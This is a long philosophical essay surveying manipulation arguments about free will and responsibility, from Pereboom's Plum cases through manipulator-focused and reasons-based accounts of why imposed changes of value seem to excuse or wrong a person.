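Derk Pereboom uses the similarity between manipulated and ordinary people for the opposite purpose. In his four cases, which Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out, Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White and does so for selfish reasons. Each time, he acts from desires he wants to be moved by, he can respond to reasons against killing, and he can grasp moral reasons and control himself by them. The cases differ in what makes him selfish:

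1. **Direct control.** Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about White. This strengthens his egoistic reasoning enough to guarantee that he decides to kill her, which he would not otherwise have done.
2. **Programming.** Neuroscientists create Plum and program him at the start of his life to reason egoistically much of the time. They never touch him again.
3. **Strict upbringing.** Rigorous training at home and in his community gives him the same tendency.
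4. **Ordinary determinism.** Plum is a normal human being in a deterministic world.

Pereboom holds that Plum isn't responsible in the button case. He finds no difference between any two neighbouring cases that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either. The best explanation, he thinks, is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases. The neuroscientists' involvement doesn't explain it, because Plum would be equally excused if a machine that came into existence by chance did the same to him.

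But if the four cases really are alike, one can also reason from the ordinary case back to the manipulated ones. In *Resisting the manipulation argument*, McKenna (2014) continues a debate with Pereboom in which he takes what he calls a hard line, resisting the intuition that a radically manipulated person isn't responsible. He argues that an open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that ordinary Plum is responsible, and so should be undecided about him. Since Pereboom himself claims that there is no relevant difference between the cases, she should also be undecided about Plum and the button. McKenna considers this stalemate good enough, because the burden of proof is on Pereboom.

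Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that Plum isn't responsible in the button case, 90 per cent sure that he is responsible in the ordinary case, and 90 per cent sure of each of the three claims that neighbouring cases don't differ. If she starts from the button case, her 10 per cent doubts about that verdict and the three claims add up to 40 per cent, so she should be at least 60 per cent sure that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case. If she starts from the ordinary case, she should, by the same arithmetic, be at least 60 per cent sure that he is responsible in the button case. She can't consistently keep all these levels of confidence, but the similarity of the cases doesn't determine which she should change.

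McKenna and others point to real people whom events have changed without their consent to make the hard line easier to accept. In one example, a child watches a parent die slowly of cancer, which shapes her character, and we still hold her responsible as an adult. A defender of the historical view can agree that she is responsible, because she lived through those years and responded to them. The example shows that a cause needn't excuse someone just because she didn't choose it, but it doesn't settle whether changing someone's values at the push of a button is the same sort of cause.

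Other defenders recommend considering the decision from Plum's point of view, in which he has reasons and must choose. Moore objects that this perspective can mislead. If a scientist stimulated Plum's brain to make him see a beach, he would still be in a laboratory, and we should trust the outside view. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Plum's belief about the beach is false, but his desire to kill White isn't, whatever caused it.

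### If nobody's values earn blame

The *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains that the responsibility Pereboom rejects is based on basic desert, in which a person deserves blame simply because she knowingly did wrong, and not because blaming her would do some good. He thinks that no form of indeterminism allowed by our best physical theories would restore this responsibility. If he is right, then like Sally, someone who slowly drifted into cruelty doesn't deserve blame in this sense for what she does. The many small experiences that changed her were beyond her control, and ultimately so was her response to them.

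Frankfurt and Pereboom thus both deny that drift has an advantage over imposition when it comes to responsibility. Frankfurt thinks people can be responsible for either kind of value, while Pereboom thinks they deserve no praise or blame for either. But Pereboom argues that morality, rational deliberation and a sense of meaning in life would survive even if no one deserved praise or blame, along with a forward-looking kind of responsibility. His followers could still forbid operations like Sally's and welcome changes that come from reflection, but for reasons other than what people deserve.

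A case that De Marco and Cyr adapt from Mele provides some evidence against Pereboom's explanation of our reactions. Manipulators change a kind woman called Paru much as they changed Sally, but in a world where determinism is false. Until the last moment, she might kill one neighbour, kill his twin, or fall unconscious. She kills the first neighbour. Many people would excuse her even though nothing determined her choice. If so, we probably excuse Sally because of something more specific than determinism, and that excuse may not extend to everyone. Paru is also a problem for Frankfurt, because she passes his test and still seems to have an excuse.

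### From the arm to the brain

Moore's main argument against the hard line starts with a murder that no one would blame on Plum. A mad scientist attaches a device to Plum's arm and presses a button. Plum's muscles contract, his finger pulls a trigger, and White dies while Plum looks on, bewildered. The scientist then moves the device to the neurons in Plum's brain that control movement, with the same result. She keeps moving it back along the causal chain, one neuron at a time, until she reaches the regions where Plum deliberates.

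From there, Moore adds parts of Plum's psychology in stages. At first, an intention to shoot comes out of nowhere. Then Plum also has a desire to kill and selfish reasons for it, but the scientist has suppressed his moral reasoning. Next, his moral reasoning works, but the selfish reasons outweigh it. Finally, the scientist stimulates the brain region that makes Plum want to be the sort of person who wants White dead. This meets Frankfurt's conditions, but it is only one more intervention in Plum's brain. Moore finds it incredible that this could turn a puppet into a murderer.

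The puppet is an old figure in this debate. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* quotes Richard Taylor, who in 1963 described a physiologist who induces a man's every volition by pushing buttons, including the volition to squeeze a trigger. Frankfurt's conditions ask for much more than a volition, and his defenders can say that the additions matter because of what they are, however little stimulation it takes to produce them. A signature adds only a little ink to a contract. (Then again, so does a forged one.)

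The gradual steps prove less than they seem to. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but repeating this eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. Moore also acknowledges that Maria Sekatskaya has built a series in the opposite direction. In her first case, a colleague tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White, and Plum is responsible when he does. In the later cases, a neuroscientist poses as the colleague, then makes Plum hallucinate the colleague, then implants a false memory of the conversation, and finally produces the desire directly. If no single step removes Plum's responsibility, he is still responsible in the last case.

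Moore replies that a person isn't responsible if forces beyond her control completely cause her to act. This lets him reject Sekatskaya's starting point whenever the colleague's words leave Plum only one possible decision. But anyone who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism already rejects Moore's test, so the series of cases has to persuade them without it.

The series also depends on a flawed step. When Moore's scientist reaches the deliberating part of the brain, she makes Plum want to kill White and at the same time fires his motor neurons. His arm would have moved whatever he wanted. Frankfurt can excuse him for that reason, because a desire is a person's will only if it actually moves him. In Pereboom's button case, Plum's selfish reasoning does lead to his decision, so a verdict on Moore's Plum doesn't automatically apply to Pereboom's.

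### Who guides the decision

Buckareff thinks Plum does even less in the button case than either side supposes. He argues from the theory of action, in which a person can cause an event by wanting it without doing it intentionally. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope and knows he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire causes the fall, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally, because the desire loosens his grip through nervousness instead of through his control of his hands.

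A chain of causes can also go wrong by passing through another person. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intention and decides to send his muscles exactly the signals needed to carry it out. The man's body does what he intended, but the neurophysiologist controls it. Buckareff argues that the button case has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, and the neuroscientists intervene to guarantee what he decides.

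On Buckareff's account, an exercise of agency has to meet two conditions. The person must form her own intention in response to reasons, and her own capacities must then guide the process until she has carried out that intention. Plum meets the first condition, since he sets out to decide, but not the second, because the neuroscientists guide the process. His "decision" therefore isn't his intentional act, and he can't be responsible for it. The process would still not be Plum's if the neuroscientists had only made the outcome more likely, so the problem isn't determinism. Ordinary Plum guides his own decision, so Pereboom can't infer that he isn't responsible from the fact that manipulated Plum isn't.

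Outside help doesn't always take away a person's agency. If brain damage had left Plum unable to make decisions, an implant that restored that ability would become part of him, because it would serve his aims and have none of its own.

The best reply to Buckareff is that, in Pereboom's current version, the neuroscientists press the button *before* Plum starts to deliberate, and he does the rest himself. Pereboom compares the effect to hearing that the home team has lost, which can make someone more selfish for a while without stopping him from acting. Buckareff answers that a fan responds to something in his surroundings, and that nobody is using the loss to guarantee what he does. But this answer relies heavily on the neuroscientists' intentions. If the machine that Pereboom imagines forming by chance had pressed the button, no one's intentions would have been part of the causal chain, and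 many people would still excuse Plum.

Buckareff leaves open the cases of the programmed Plum and the strictly raised Plum, and he finds McKenna's hard line attractive for such cases. His argument doesn't obviously excuse Sally either, because the psychologists had finished by the time she woke up, and nobody steered her while she thought about George, made her plan and carried it out.

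## The view that the wrong lies in subjection to another's will

Buckareff's argument covers only a manipulator who interferes while his victim is deciding. Some philosophers think that another agent can spoil what a person does long after the interference has stopped, or even if it happened before the person was born. On their manipulator-focused view, an imposed change is objectionable because it subjects someone to another's will. The psychologists' involvement would then make Sally's case relevantly different from Natalie's, which involves a storm.

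### Ernie and Bernie

Much of this view's appeal comes from another of Mele's cases. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its present state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, having worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie turns out sane and unusually self-controlled. When the day comes, he deliberates, judges that the act that will bring about the event is best, and does it. Bernie has the same mind and does the same thing, but his zygote came about in the ordinary way.

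Suppose the act is a murder. De Marco and Cyr expect many people to judge that Ernie is not responsible for it, or at least that he is less responsible than Bernie. Bypassing can't explain this, since Ernie had no capacities to bypass when Diana acted, and neither can his present state of mind, which is the same as Bernie's. The only remaining difference seems to be Diana's involvement.

Perhaps people blame Diana so heavily that they overlook Ernie's share. De Marco and Cyr note that one can rule this out by following Mele and stipulating that Diana is "stark raving mad" and so not responsible for anything. If Ernie still seems to have an excuse, it isn't because people are blaming her instead. Some philosophers, however, hold that Ernie is responsible even though Sally is not, and Mele takes this possibility seriously.

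### The monarch's prisoner

Gideon Yaffe (2003) was more interested in indoctrination by ordinary people over many years, which resembles drift more than Sally's operation does. In his main example, someone confines a child to a dark room from a very early age to make him docile and unlikely ever to act against a certain monarch. Another child suffers the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune, and both grow up equally docile.

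Yaffe thinks the first child is less free because his captor would have noticed and corrected any defiance he began to show. If the unlucky child had begun to show defiance, nobody would have corrected it, and he would have become a different sort of person. The captor tracks the result he wants, so "fewer lives are available" to his prisoner. Suppose the years in the room could have gone in 100 ways, and in 30 of them something, such as an overheard song, would have given a child a taste for liberty. The unlucky child could have become a rebel in any of those 30, but the prisoner could have become one in only two if his captor would have caught and undone the other 28 lapses.

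Yaffe thinks a captor who can't make such corrections leaves his prisoner's freedom intact. His example is a monarch who is determined to prevent any rescue but can't control his own servants. He also thinks that a robotic tutor could track a pupil's development without intending anything. So on his account the fault lies in the correcting, which usually but not always comes from another person's will.

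Yaffe's account has trouble with a manipulator who is ready to intervene but never does. In a type of example that Frankfurt devised in 1969, a neuroscientist secretly monitors Frank's brain and will step in if Frank is not about to make a certain choice. Frank makes that choice unprompted, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Fewer lives are available to Frank too, yet he seems fully responsible. De Marco and Cyr suggest adding a requirement that the manipulator must actually have intervened. This gives the right answer about Frank, but then having fewer available lives is no longer enough to explain why anyone is less free.

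### Intentions, ideas, tools and sources

Later versions of the view focus on Ernie. Robyn Repko Waller (2014) holds that a person deserves less blame or praise for an act if another agent effectively intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about, unless she deliberately got that agent to form the intention. On her view, Ernie deserves less blame than Bernie because Diana effectively intended the murder he commits, while no other agent intended Bernie's.

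This principle is broad. It implies that if a friend tells Carl, Mele's reluctant snacker, that he has been cranky and should eat a chocolate bar, and he does, he deserves less blame than if he had thought of it himself. Waller notes that the reduction may be very small. But the reduction in Ernie's case is supposed to be large, and her principle doesn't explain why. She argues that Diana's design dictates everything Ernie does, whereas Carl's manipulator wants only a single act. De Marco and Cyr reply that Diana might have cared about only one of Ernie's acts, and that even then he would seem no more responsible for it.

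Eric Christian Barnes (2015) connects freedom with creativity. For Barnes, a person acts creatively if he acts in a way his community has not communicated to him, and he is fully free only if he does so in at least one nearby possible world (roughly, a way things could easily have gone). Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she directly shaped him, and he thinks she communicated the murder to him. De Marco and Cyr can't see how adjusting a zygote communicates anything. Barnes's definition is meant to exclude someone who merely draws another's attention to a sign, yet drawing attention to a sign seems closer to communication than what Diana did.

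Marcela Herdova (2021) argues that Ernie is Diana's tool. She lists six typical features of being someone's tool, and thinks that a person who has enough of them is less free and less responsible, or not free or responsible at all:

- The user covertly ensures, without the person's consent, that he acts in certain ways.
- The user has an interest in his acting in those ways.
- He would not otherwise have acted in those ways or had the psychology he has, and in some cases would not have existed.
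- If the user had wanted him to do something else, he would have done it.
- The user bypasses his reason, arranges things so that reason recommends only one course, or gives him exactly the rational faculties that suit the user.
- He has no such influence over the user.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) define the causal source of an act as the earlier cause with the strongest link to it. A link is stronger if it lets us predict the effects of more changes to the cause while the circumstances stay fixed, and if it holds under more changes in the circumstances. For example, shooting someone in the heart is more stably linked to death than shooting him in the leg, because a nearby doctor could save him from the leg wound.

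They argue that Diana's decision is more strongly linked to the murder than Ernie's own. Suppose that just after Ernie decides, his sister texts him to say that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets about the murder and walks away. Ernie's decision couldn't have taken the message into account, but Diana would have foreseen it and built a different zygote. They conclude that Diana is the source of the murder Ernie commits, whereas Bernie is the source of the one he commits.

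The two measures can give different results. Hannah Tierney and David Glick give the example of a mob boss who orders a hitman to kill someone. The boss's decision is more stably linked to the death, but the hitman chooses the time and method, so we can learn more about how the murder will go from changes in the hitman's decision. Sally's psychologists may be in the boss's position, since they wanted a murder and left her to plan it. If so, neither their link to the murder nor hers is stronger on both measures, and Deery and Nahmias can't say that the psychologists are its source.

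### Dead, clumsy and careless manipulators

De Marco and Cyr test these proposals by changing facts about the manipulators while leaving the victim's new values much the same. If a proposal is right, changing the facts it relies on should change our verdict on the victim.

In the simplest test, the psychologists die as soon as they have finished with Sally. Her excuse seems just as good as before, although nobody is left to correct her if she strays. This counts against Yaffe's account if it requires the manipulator to keep watching. He could answer that skilled manipulators make their corrections in advance, when they plan the operation. Continued watching would then be necessary for an ordinary captor but not for a goddess.

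In three other test cases, the psychologists get results they didn't intend. In the first, a second neighbour, Henry, sees Sally disposing of George's body, so she kills him too, which the psychologists had not foreseen. In the second, they make a small mistake, and she kills Henry instead of George. In the third, they have the wrong address and operate on Sally instead of a woman called Hallie. Anyone who excused Sally in the original case will probably excuse her in all three. But nobody intended these killings or communicated the idea of them to her, so Waller and Barnes can't explain why she would be excused. Herdova has trouble explaining it too, because most of the features on her list are missing. Carl's case, with its implanted cravings, has all but one of those features, so her list may excuse him for eating a snack more than it excuses Sally for killing Henry.

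Yaffe has less trouble with Henry's death, since the psychologists may have tracked Sally's general readiness to kill without planning each victim. He has more trouble with the wrong-address case, because the psychologists weren't tracking Sally at all. Deery and Nahmias may have trouble with all three killings, because each depends partly on luck.

A natural repair is to say that Sally's responsibility falls further the more closely her act fits what the manipulators wanted, but this doesn't seem to work. Killing Henry partly fits, since it is at least a killing. Suppose instead that they had wanted her to bake her neighbour a pie, and a blunder in the operation made her a murderer. Her excuse seems no weaker, even though the murder doesn't fit their intention at all.

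Another test case replaces the expert team with a beginner. In his first attempt, an unskilled surgeon tries to turn a sweet-natured woman, Nelida, into a killer, and succeeds by pure luck. Most of his later patients die during surgery. Nelida, an excellent shot, deliberates and then kills her neighbour Juan. Her decision is far more strongly linked to Juan's death than the surgeon's is, because the slightest change would have ruined the operation. On Deery and Nahmias's account, she is therefore the source of the murder. The surgeon's incompetence also creates difficulties for Yaffe's and Herdova's accounts. Waller can still partly excuse Nelida, provided that an intention can be effective through luck.

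The last of these manipulators changes someone's values through carelessness. Mac is driving to his next victim with a machine that rewrites people's values by radio, which he has left switched on with a coffee cup on top. He drifts onto a rumble strip, the cup falls on the button, and the signal hits Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour Pablo. None of the five proposals easily excuses her, because nobody meant to change her and the accident could easily not have happened.

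Now suppose that Claudia was the victim Mac was driving to see. If the cup had not fallen, he would have used the machine on her at her house. Mac's plan is now strongly linked to the murder, so Deery and Nahmias can excuse her, and so can Yaffe if we add the requirement of actual intervention. But the cup still hit the button and changed her in the same way, so it would be strange if her responsibility depended on where Mac was driving.

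These cases suggest that people excuse Sally because of what happened to her mind, whoever did it and however well they did it. They support an explanation based on bypassing, which needs no manipulator and so gives the same answer in all of them. But that explanation still can't excuse Ernie. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has to accept some counterintuitive result, and they don't think the manipulator-focused approach must fail. One could also excuse Sally on the basis of bypassing and Ernie on the basis of Diana's design, but the main argument for the manipulator-focused approach would then rest almost entirely on Ernie's case, which involves a goddess.

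### A machine that nobody controls

Xiaofei Liu defends the manipulator-focused view by questioning the intuition that victims of mindless causes have an excuse. In his 2022 example, signals from a radio machine that nobody controls give Plum his character and his ways of thinking. Plum otherwise reasons like anyone else, and he kills White. Liu sees no relevant difference between this Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic world, whose character also comes from causes that nobody controls. On his account, if ordinary people are responsible, so is Plum, and the case is not a counterexample to the view.

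Liu then poses a dilemma for defenders of bypassing. If they excuse Plum, they must excuse everybody in a deterministic world, because causes beyond people's control shape everyone in it. If they hold Plum responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a person operates the machine, which they wanted to avoid.

De Marco replies that Liu's description fits two different machines. A strong one suddenly reverses Plum's values, as the storm reversed Natalie's. Defenders of the bypassing view can excuse this Plum without excusing everyone, since determinism doesn't imply that people acquire all their values through sudden reversals that bypass their judgement. A weak machine only prompts Plum to see his situation in a certain light. He is then responsible for killing White, whether or not a person sent the signal, just as he would be if a friend's remark had provoked him. De Marco thinks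 neither verdict is hard to accept.

De Marco's reply works because Liu needs the strong machine for one half of the dilemma and the weak one for the other. The reply is less decisive about a slow campaign. De Marco imagines a manipulator who sends Plum weak signals throughout his life, until one tips him into deciding to kill White. Considered as a single plan, this looks like a lifelong assault on Plum, but it is also a long series of choices that he controlled, and no single signal affected any of them much. De Marco isn't sure what people will think of this Plum.

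If nobody had planned the signals, the process would be close to ordinary drift. The bypassing view requires us to treat Plum the same way whether or not there was a plan, while the manipulator-focused view allows us to treat him differently. The plan clearly affects how we should judge the manipulator, but it is much less clear that it affects how responsible Plum is for killing White.

### Living under a foreign will

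Someone may be fully responsible for what she does and still lack a kind of freedom worth having. Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* describes this freedom as not being subject to foreign wills. Another person's will is not foreign to her if she could understand what that person intends and how, and would not reject it if she knew. Her acceptance must not itself result from subjection, so Sally's contentment in the morning doesn't count, because the psychologists produced it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit, however, is not subject to a foreign will.

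On this account, good arguments can also subject people to a foreign will. Garnett's example is a religious fundamentalist who cares more about keeping her faith than about following the evidence. Forcing her to listen to arguments for atheism would do this to her, however rational the arguments were. This might not count as wrong under Mele's test for bypassing.

Subjection comes in degrees, which depend on how strongly the person would reject the other's intention, how much more likely the influence makes the intended act, and how specific the intention is. Garnett uses the second factor to correct Yaffe. The captor makes it less likely that the child will turn out differently, which is a form of control over the child. He doesn't remove any of the child's options, because an option is something a person can choose, and people don't usually choose what motivates them.

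The account has to explain why parents and teachers don't leave everybody unfree. Garnett compares two imaginary schools. At Indoctrination High, teachers instil a fixed set of beliefs and values that no later evidence can shake. At Enlightened College, teachers train pupils to criticize what they learn, and want them to believe whatever turns out to be true. This aim is much less specific, and the teachers can't predict where it will lead. The College's former pupils are still subject to their teachers to some extent, but Garnett thinks a good life requires only enough independence, not complete independence.

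Ordinary indoctrinators need rigid minds because they can't predict flexible ones. Diana can, so she controls Ernie at least as tightly while leaving him free to revise his opinions. He therefore lacks an important kind of freedom, and Garnett thinks this makes it easier to accept that he may deserve blame. (Sally can lack it too without being any less to blame.)

Independence from others does not guarantee a good life. A teacher could make his pupils unpredictable by implanting devices that generate beliefs at random. They would be largely free of his will, but too irrational to live well. Similarly, no one rules Natalie, but she is no better off for it.

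### Alien values and wronged people

The manipulator-focused view can support two claims about Sally. One is that the values she woke up with are not hers, and the other is that the psychologists wronged her. Most of the proposals above are about responsibility, so they would support the first claim only with a further argument linking responsibility to ownership. The second claim is much easier to support. If someone tattoos a man while he is unconscious, the man has a complaint even though the tattoo is now as much a part of his skin as a birthmark, and even if he grows fond of it. Similarly, the psychologists would have wronged Sally even if Frankfurt is right that her new values are fully her own.

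The wrong can also be too small to affect responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes everyday manipulation from the global manipulation discussed in the free will debate, which reprograms all or most of someone's mind. Carl, for example, may be responsible for his nine snacks and still be reasonably furious about the subliminal messages.

Most of De Marco and Cyr's test cases are easy to handle if we ask who wronged whom. Manipulators who die after the operation have already wronged Sally. The beginner wronged Nelida by trying, and succeeding by luck is no defence. The team with the wrong address wronged Sally as a gunman wrongs a bystander he hits. Mac was reckless if he hit Claudia by chance, and did something worse if he was already on his way to her. His intentions affect how badly he behaved, but we don't have to match them to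 everything she does afterwards.

Ernie is the harder case. Diana destroyed nothing he cared about and overrode no objection of his, because he did not exist yet. If she had wanted something else, he might never have existed. He could still complain that she made him for her own purposes and that those purposes included a murder. But his complaint is less straightforward than Sally's, so his case gives rather little support to the claim about wrongs, even though it gives the most support to the manipulator-focused account of responsibility.

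Sally and Natalie lost the same things, but only Sally can resent someone for it, demand an apology or go to court. Most drift is like Natalie's case. Nobody made Carel and Kidd's white resident change his mind about the police, so nobody wronged him by changing it. This partly explains why people react differently to the two kinds of change, since we can forbid psychologists to operate on sleeping neighbours but can't forbid storms. It doesn't follow that drifted values are better or more truly a person's own.

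### The right to find out who one will become

If the psychologists wronged Sally, they had a duty to her to leave her values alone. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) defends a related duty by asking when we may try to stop someone from making a transformative choice. In one of his examples, Adam is considering whether to become a parent, and his brother Charlie considers trying to prevent it. Akhlaghi counts force, coercion, manipulation and even rational persuasion as interference.

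Akhlaghi rejects three accounts of when Charlie may interfere with Adam's choice about becoming a parent: when parenthood would be bad for Adam, when interfering is in Adam's best interests, and when staying childless has the higher expected utility. Charlie may know what it was like to hold his own baby, but Adam has a different history and might feel dread where Charlie felt joy. Even if Charlie could predict Adam's later interests, he would still have to decide whether they count for more than Adam's present ones. Yet some interference must be permissible, because anyone may stop a person who wants to find out what a killing spree would be like.

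Akhlaghi argues that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to make a transformative choice and discover how their lives will go and who they will become. Others therefore have a duty not to interfere unless something outweighs that right. The right rests on the value of self-making. Adam can't control how parenthood will change him, but if he makes the choice himself, he helps make the person he becomes. Because the right belongs to the person who now faces the choice, Charlie doesn't have to weigh Adam's present self against a future one, as he would under Pettigrew's method.

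The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's core values. It therefore takes much more to justify interfering with a decision to go to university than with a decision to try a cheeseburger for the first time. The would-be killer has the right too, but the wrongness of killing people to learn about oneself outweighs it. Akhlaghi leaves open exactly how strong the right is and what else can outweigh it. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) challenges every part of his account.

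His most surprising claim is that good arguments can violate the right. Charlie might press his case so early or so forcefully that Adam has no chance to think for himself, or he might speak as if he knew what fatherhood would be like for Adam. The claim is plausible if Charlie is bluffing. But if he says only that he found the first year miserable and that Adam should bear this in mind, he has given Adam something to think about and left him to decide.

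Akhlaghi's right protects people who want to make a transformative choice, which was not Sally's situation. *Don't Tell Me to Change* (Silver, 2026) argues for a right that fits her case better, the right *not* to undergo transformative experiences when one has the choice. Like Akhlaghi, Silver bases this right on self-authorship, because someone who declines to change affirms the choices that made her who she is. Sally's operation wasn't strictly a transformative experience, but if self-authorship is worth protecting when people choose whether to have children, it seems to matter at least as much when a team of psychologists makes the choice for someone while she sleeps.

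People whose values drift don't exercise either right, because they never notice that they have a choice to make. If a change of values had to be the person's own doing to be acceptable, much drift would fail that test, and so would the storm case. On this view, the only point in drift's favor is that nobody else took the decision away from the person.

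## Views that judge a change by its reasons or its results

Good teachers and cults both change people's values from outside, so someone who objects only to cults needs a reason other than outside influence. She might say that the teachers' pupils saw reasons to change and the cults' recruits didn't. Or she might ignore how they changed and ask whether their new values are good. On either view, it doesn't matter in itself whether a change began inside or outside the person.

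### Changing for a reason

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes changes people make in themselves from changes they merely undergo. Her criterion, taken from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is whether the person changes because she thinks she sees a reason to be different. A woman changes herself if she gets a haircut because she thinks it will look better, but not if her friends cut her hair as a prank while she sleeps.

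Sally's operation was like the prank, but Callard's examples of passive change also include a man who exercises a little less each day without noticing and a woman who loses her accent over years abroad. Raz's criterion therefore groups some slow, unnoticed changes with the operation. Callard doesn't call passive changes illegitimate, and few people would complain about a lost accent. The claim that a change of values is legitimate only if it responds to reasons goes further. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) comes close to making that claim by defending an account of autonomy as responsiveness to genuine reasons and values.

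It is hard to see how anyone could acquire a completely new value for a reason. When Callard was a vegetarian, she visited relatives in Hungary and decided that refusing their meat dishes made her a bad guest, so she set out to eat meat and even to enjoy it. She calls this self-cultivation, because she was working out what hospitality, a value she already had, required of her. By contrast, she calls her pursuit of a doctorate in classics aspiration. When she decided to start it, she could have said only something vague about a fulfilling life if asked what she hoped to gain. She translated thousands of pages, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, to find out what was worth caring about in the subject.

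Aspiration seems to face a dilemma. If a person's old values justify pursuing a new one, the new value only serves the old ones. If they don't, she seems to have no reason to pursue it, and the change looks like something that happens to her. Callard (2016) answers in *Proleptic Reasons* that she can act on a proleptic reason, like the one Daniel had for listening to jazz before he could appreciate it. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of that name, explains that a person can rationally act on a conception of the good that isn't quite right, as long as she knows it isn't.

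Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells Callard's main example, in which two students take a music class. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would refuse any shortcut that left her indifferent to music. According to Callard, Jane has a single reason with two sides, one that appeals to the person she is now and one that reflects the person she is trying to become. Pettigrew's would-be adopter could have a reason like this to act on, besides his present score of 6 and his future score of 10, if he already has some sense of what is good about being a parent.

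Katsafanas doubts that we need a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but he liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. As he kept running, it became easier and he found more to enjoy, such as sticking to his course despite the pain. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He thinks ordinary reasons explain every stage of this. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits only intellectually and have no desire to engage in them.

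Neither objection undermines the idea that people can change their values for reasons. If Katsafanas is right, doing so is even easier than Callard thinks, because a person needs only enough ordinary reason to take the next step. Some slow changes would then count as changes made for reasons, even though nobody aimed at the result.

However, Katsafanas mentions that he once had a strong desire to play in sandboxes. He lost it without trying to, and nobody would call that change illegitimate. Adults lose enthusiasms in the same way. A change can evidently be acceptable even if it isn't a response to reasons, so the view is more plausible if it concerns only the values that matter most to people.

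### What a teacher may do

Callard thinks students go to college partly to find out what to want. She rejects two common views of college teaching. One treats students as customers who already know what they want. The other treats them like children, who don't need to understand why their education is valuable because their teachers understand it for them. Her own best teacher listened intently to what she said and often replied only "Another sentence." Callard would panic, then find that she did have another sentence. She believes that she would be a different person without this teacher, but that the teacher didn't make her who she is, because the sentences expressed her own thoughts.

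If legitimacy depends on reasons, influence can be deliberate and profound without being objectionable. Garnett's account of foreign wills gave a different result for the religious fundamentalist who is forced to listen to arguments for atheism. On the reasons view, if the arguments are sound and they change her mind, nothing is wrong with the change itself, though she can still complain about being forced to listen.

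On this view, some drift is legitimate and some isn't. The change in Carel and Kidd's resident is legitimate because he was responding to what the police did, but the change in Pettigrew's police recruit isn't if she merely absorbed her colleagues' conformity. An aspirant can't just "drift down the current of value", so a young woman who goes to Europe to "find herself" isn't aspiring unless she is looking for something more specific, as Callard said in an interview with Richard Marshall.

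Callard also told Marshall that she suspects nobody can acquire a value entirely passively, though she didn't yet have an argument for this. If she is right, the psychologists didn't give Sally new values at all. But that is hard to reconcile with Callard's own account of valuing, adapted from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, because Sally seems to meet all four of its conditions by breakfast. On that account, a person values something if she believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and feels that these responses are warranted.

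### Influence that fails to track reasons

Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, applies a similar idea to the person doing the influencing. He denies that manipulators always bypass or subvert their victims' rational capacities. Suppose a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, he spends that time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. You end up with the same beliefs you would have had if you were fully informed and perfectly rational. But if you later read about the plan in his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

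Gorin explains manipulation as influence that fails to track reasons. Someone sincerely trying to persuade you will usually stop if she realises her argument is unsound, even if you still accept it. A manipulator has no such reason to stop, because he chose the argument only for its effect.

People can manipulate others even when they mean well. A doctor might tell a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation, instead of saying that 10 per cent don't, because patients are more likely to agree when they hear it that way. If she does this because the patient needs the operation, she cares about his reasons for having it. Gorin still counts this as paternalistic manipulation, because she chose her words only to make him more likely to agree.

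Sally's psychologists weren't even paternalistic, since they presumably didn't think she had any good reason to become a killer. On the reasons view, we distrust her change because nothing she saw or thought about that night bore on whether killing was good. She would have woken up with the same values however strong the case against them was. The same is true of Natalie, although nobody manipulated her.

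But a victim can respond to reasons even when the manipulator ignores them. Suppose the man with the journal gives you a sound argument for caring about prison reform, purely to win your trust. He has manipulated you, but you care about prison reform for good reasons, and it would be odd to stop when you found out what he had done. So proof of manipulation doesn't show that the resulting values are suspect. Gorin also admits that he has no general account of what makes a process track reasons, which leaves the central notion rather vague.

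He ends by arguing that there is always some moral reason against manipulating someone, unless that person is decisively unresponsive to reasons and has good reason to do what the manipulator wants. For example, there may be nothing wrong with manipulating a deranged gunman into giving up his weapon. Gorin's principle concerns behaviour, but if we extend it to values, it suggests that a second operation to restore Sally might be permissible if no argument for mercy could persuade her. If one could, her doctors should try arguing with her first.

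### Chocolate and vanilla

Tastes are a problem for the reasons view. Suppose a man prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate. Even most philosophers who believe in objective values accept that some preferences are optional, and this is surely one. Whether his preference drifts to chocolate over ten years or somebody secretly rewires his sense of taste overnight, he isn't responding to a reason. The view therefore treats the two changes alike, yet he would have a serious complaint about the rewiring and none about the drift.

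A defender could say that pleasure is a reason, so the man who drifted came to prefer chocolate because he came to enjoy it more. But he would also enjoy it more after the rewiring. The defender could add that people sometimes discover something that was already there to enjoy, as Katsafanas did with running. This is plausible for music, where practised listeners hear more, but less so for ice cream. Hearing more may be part of why learning to love jazz by attentive listening seems better than learning to love it in a cult.

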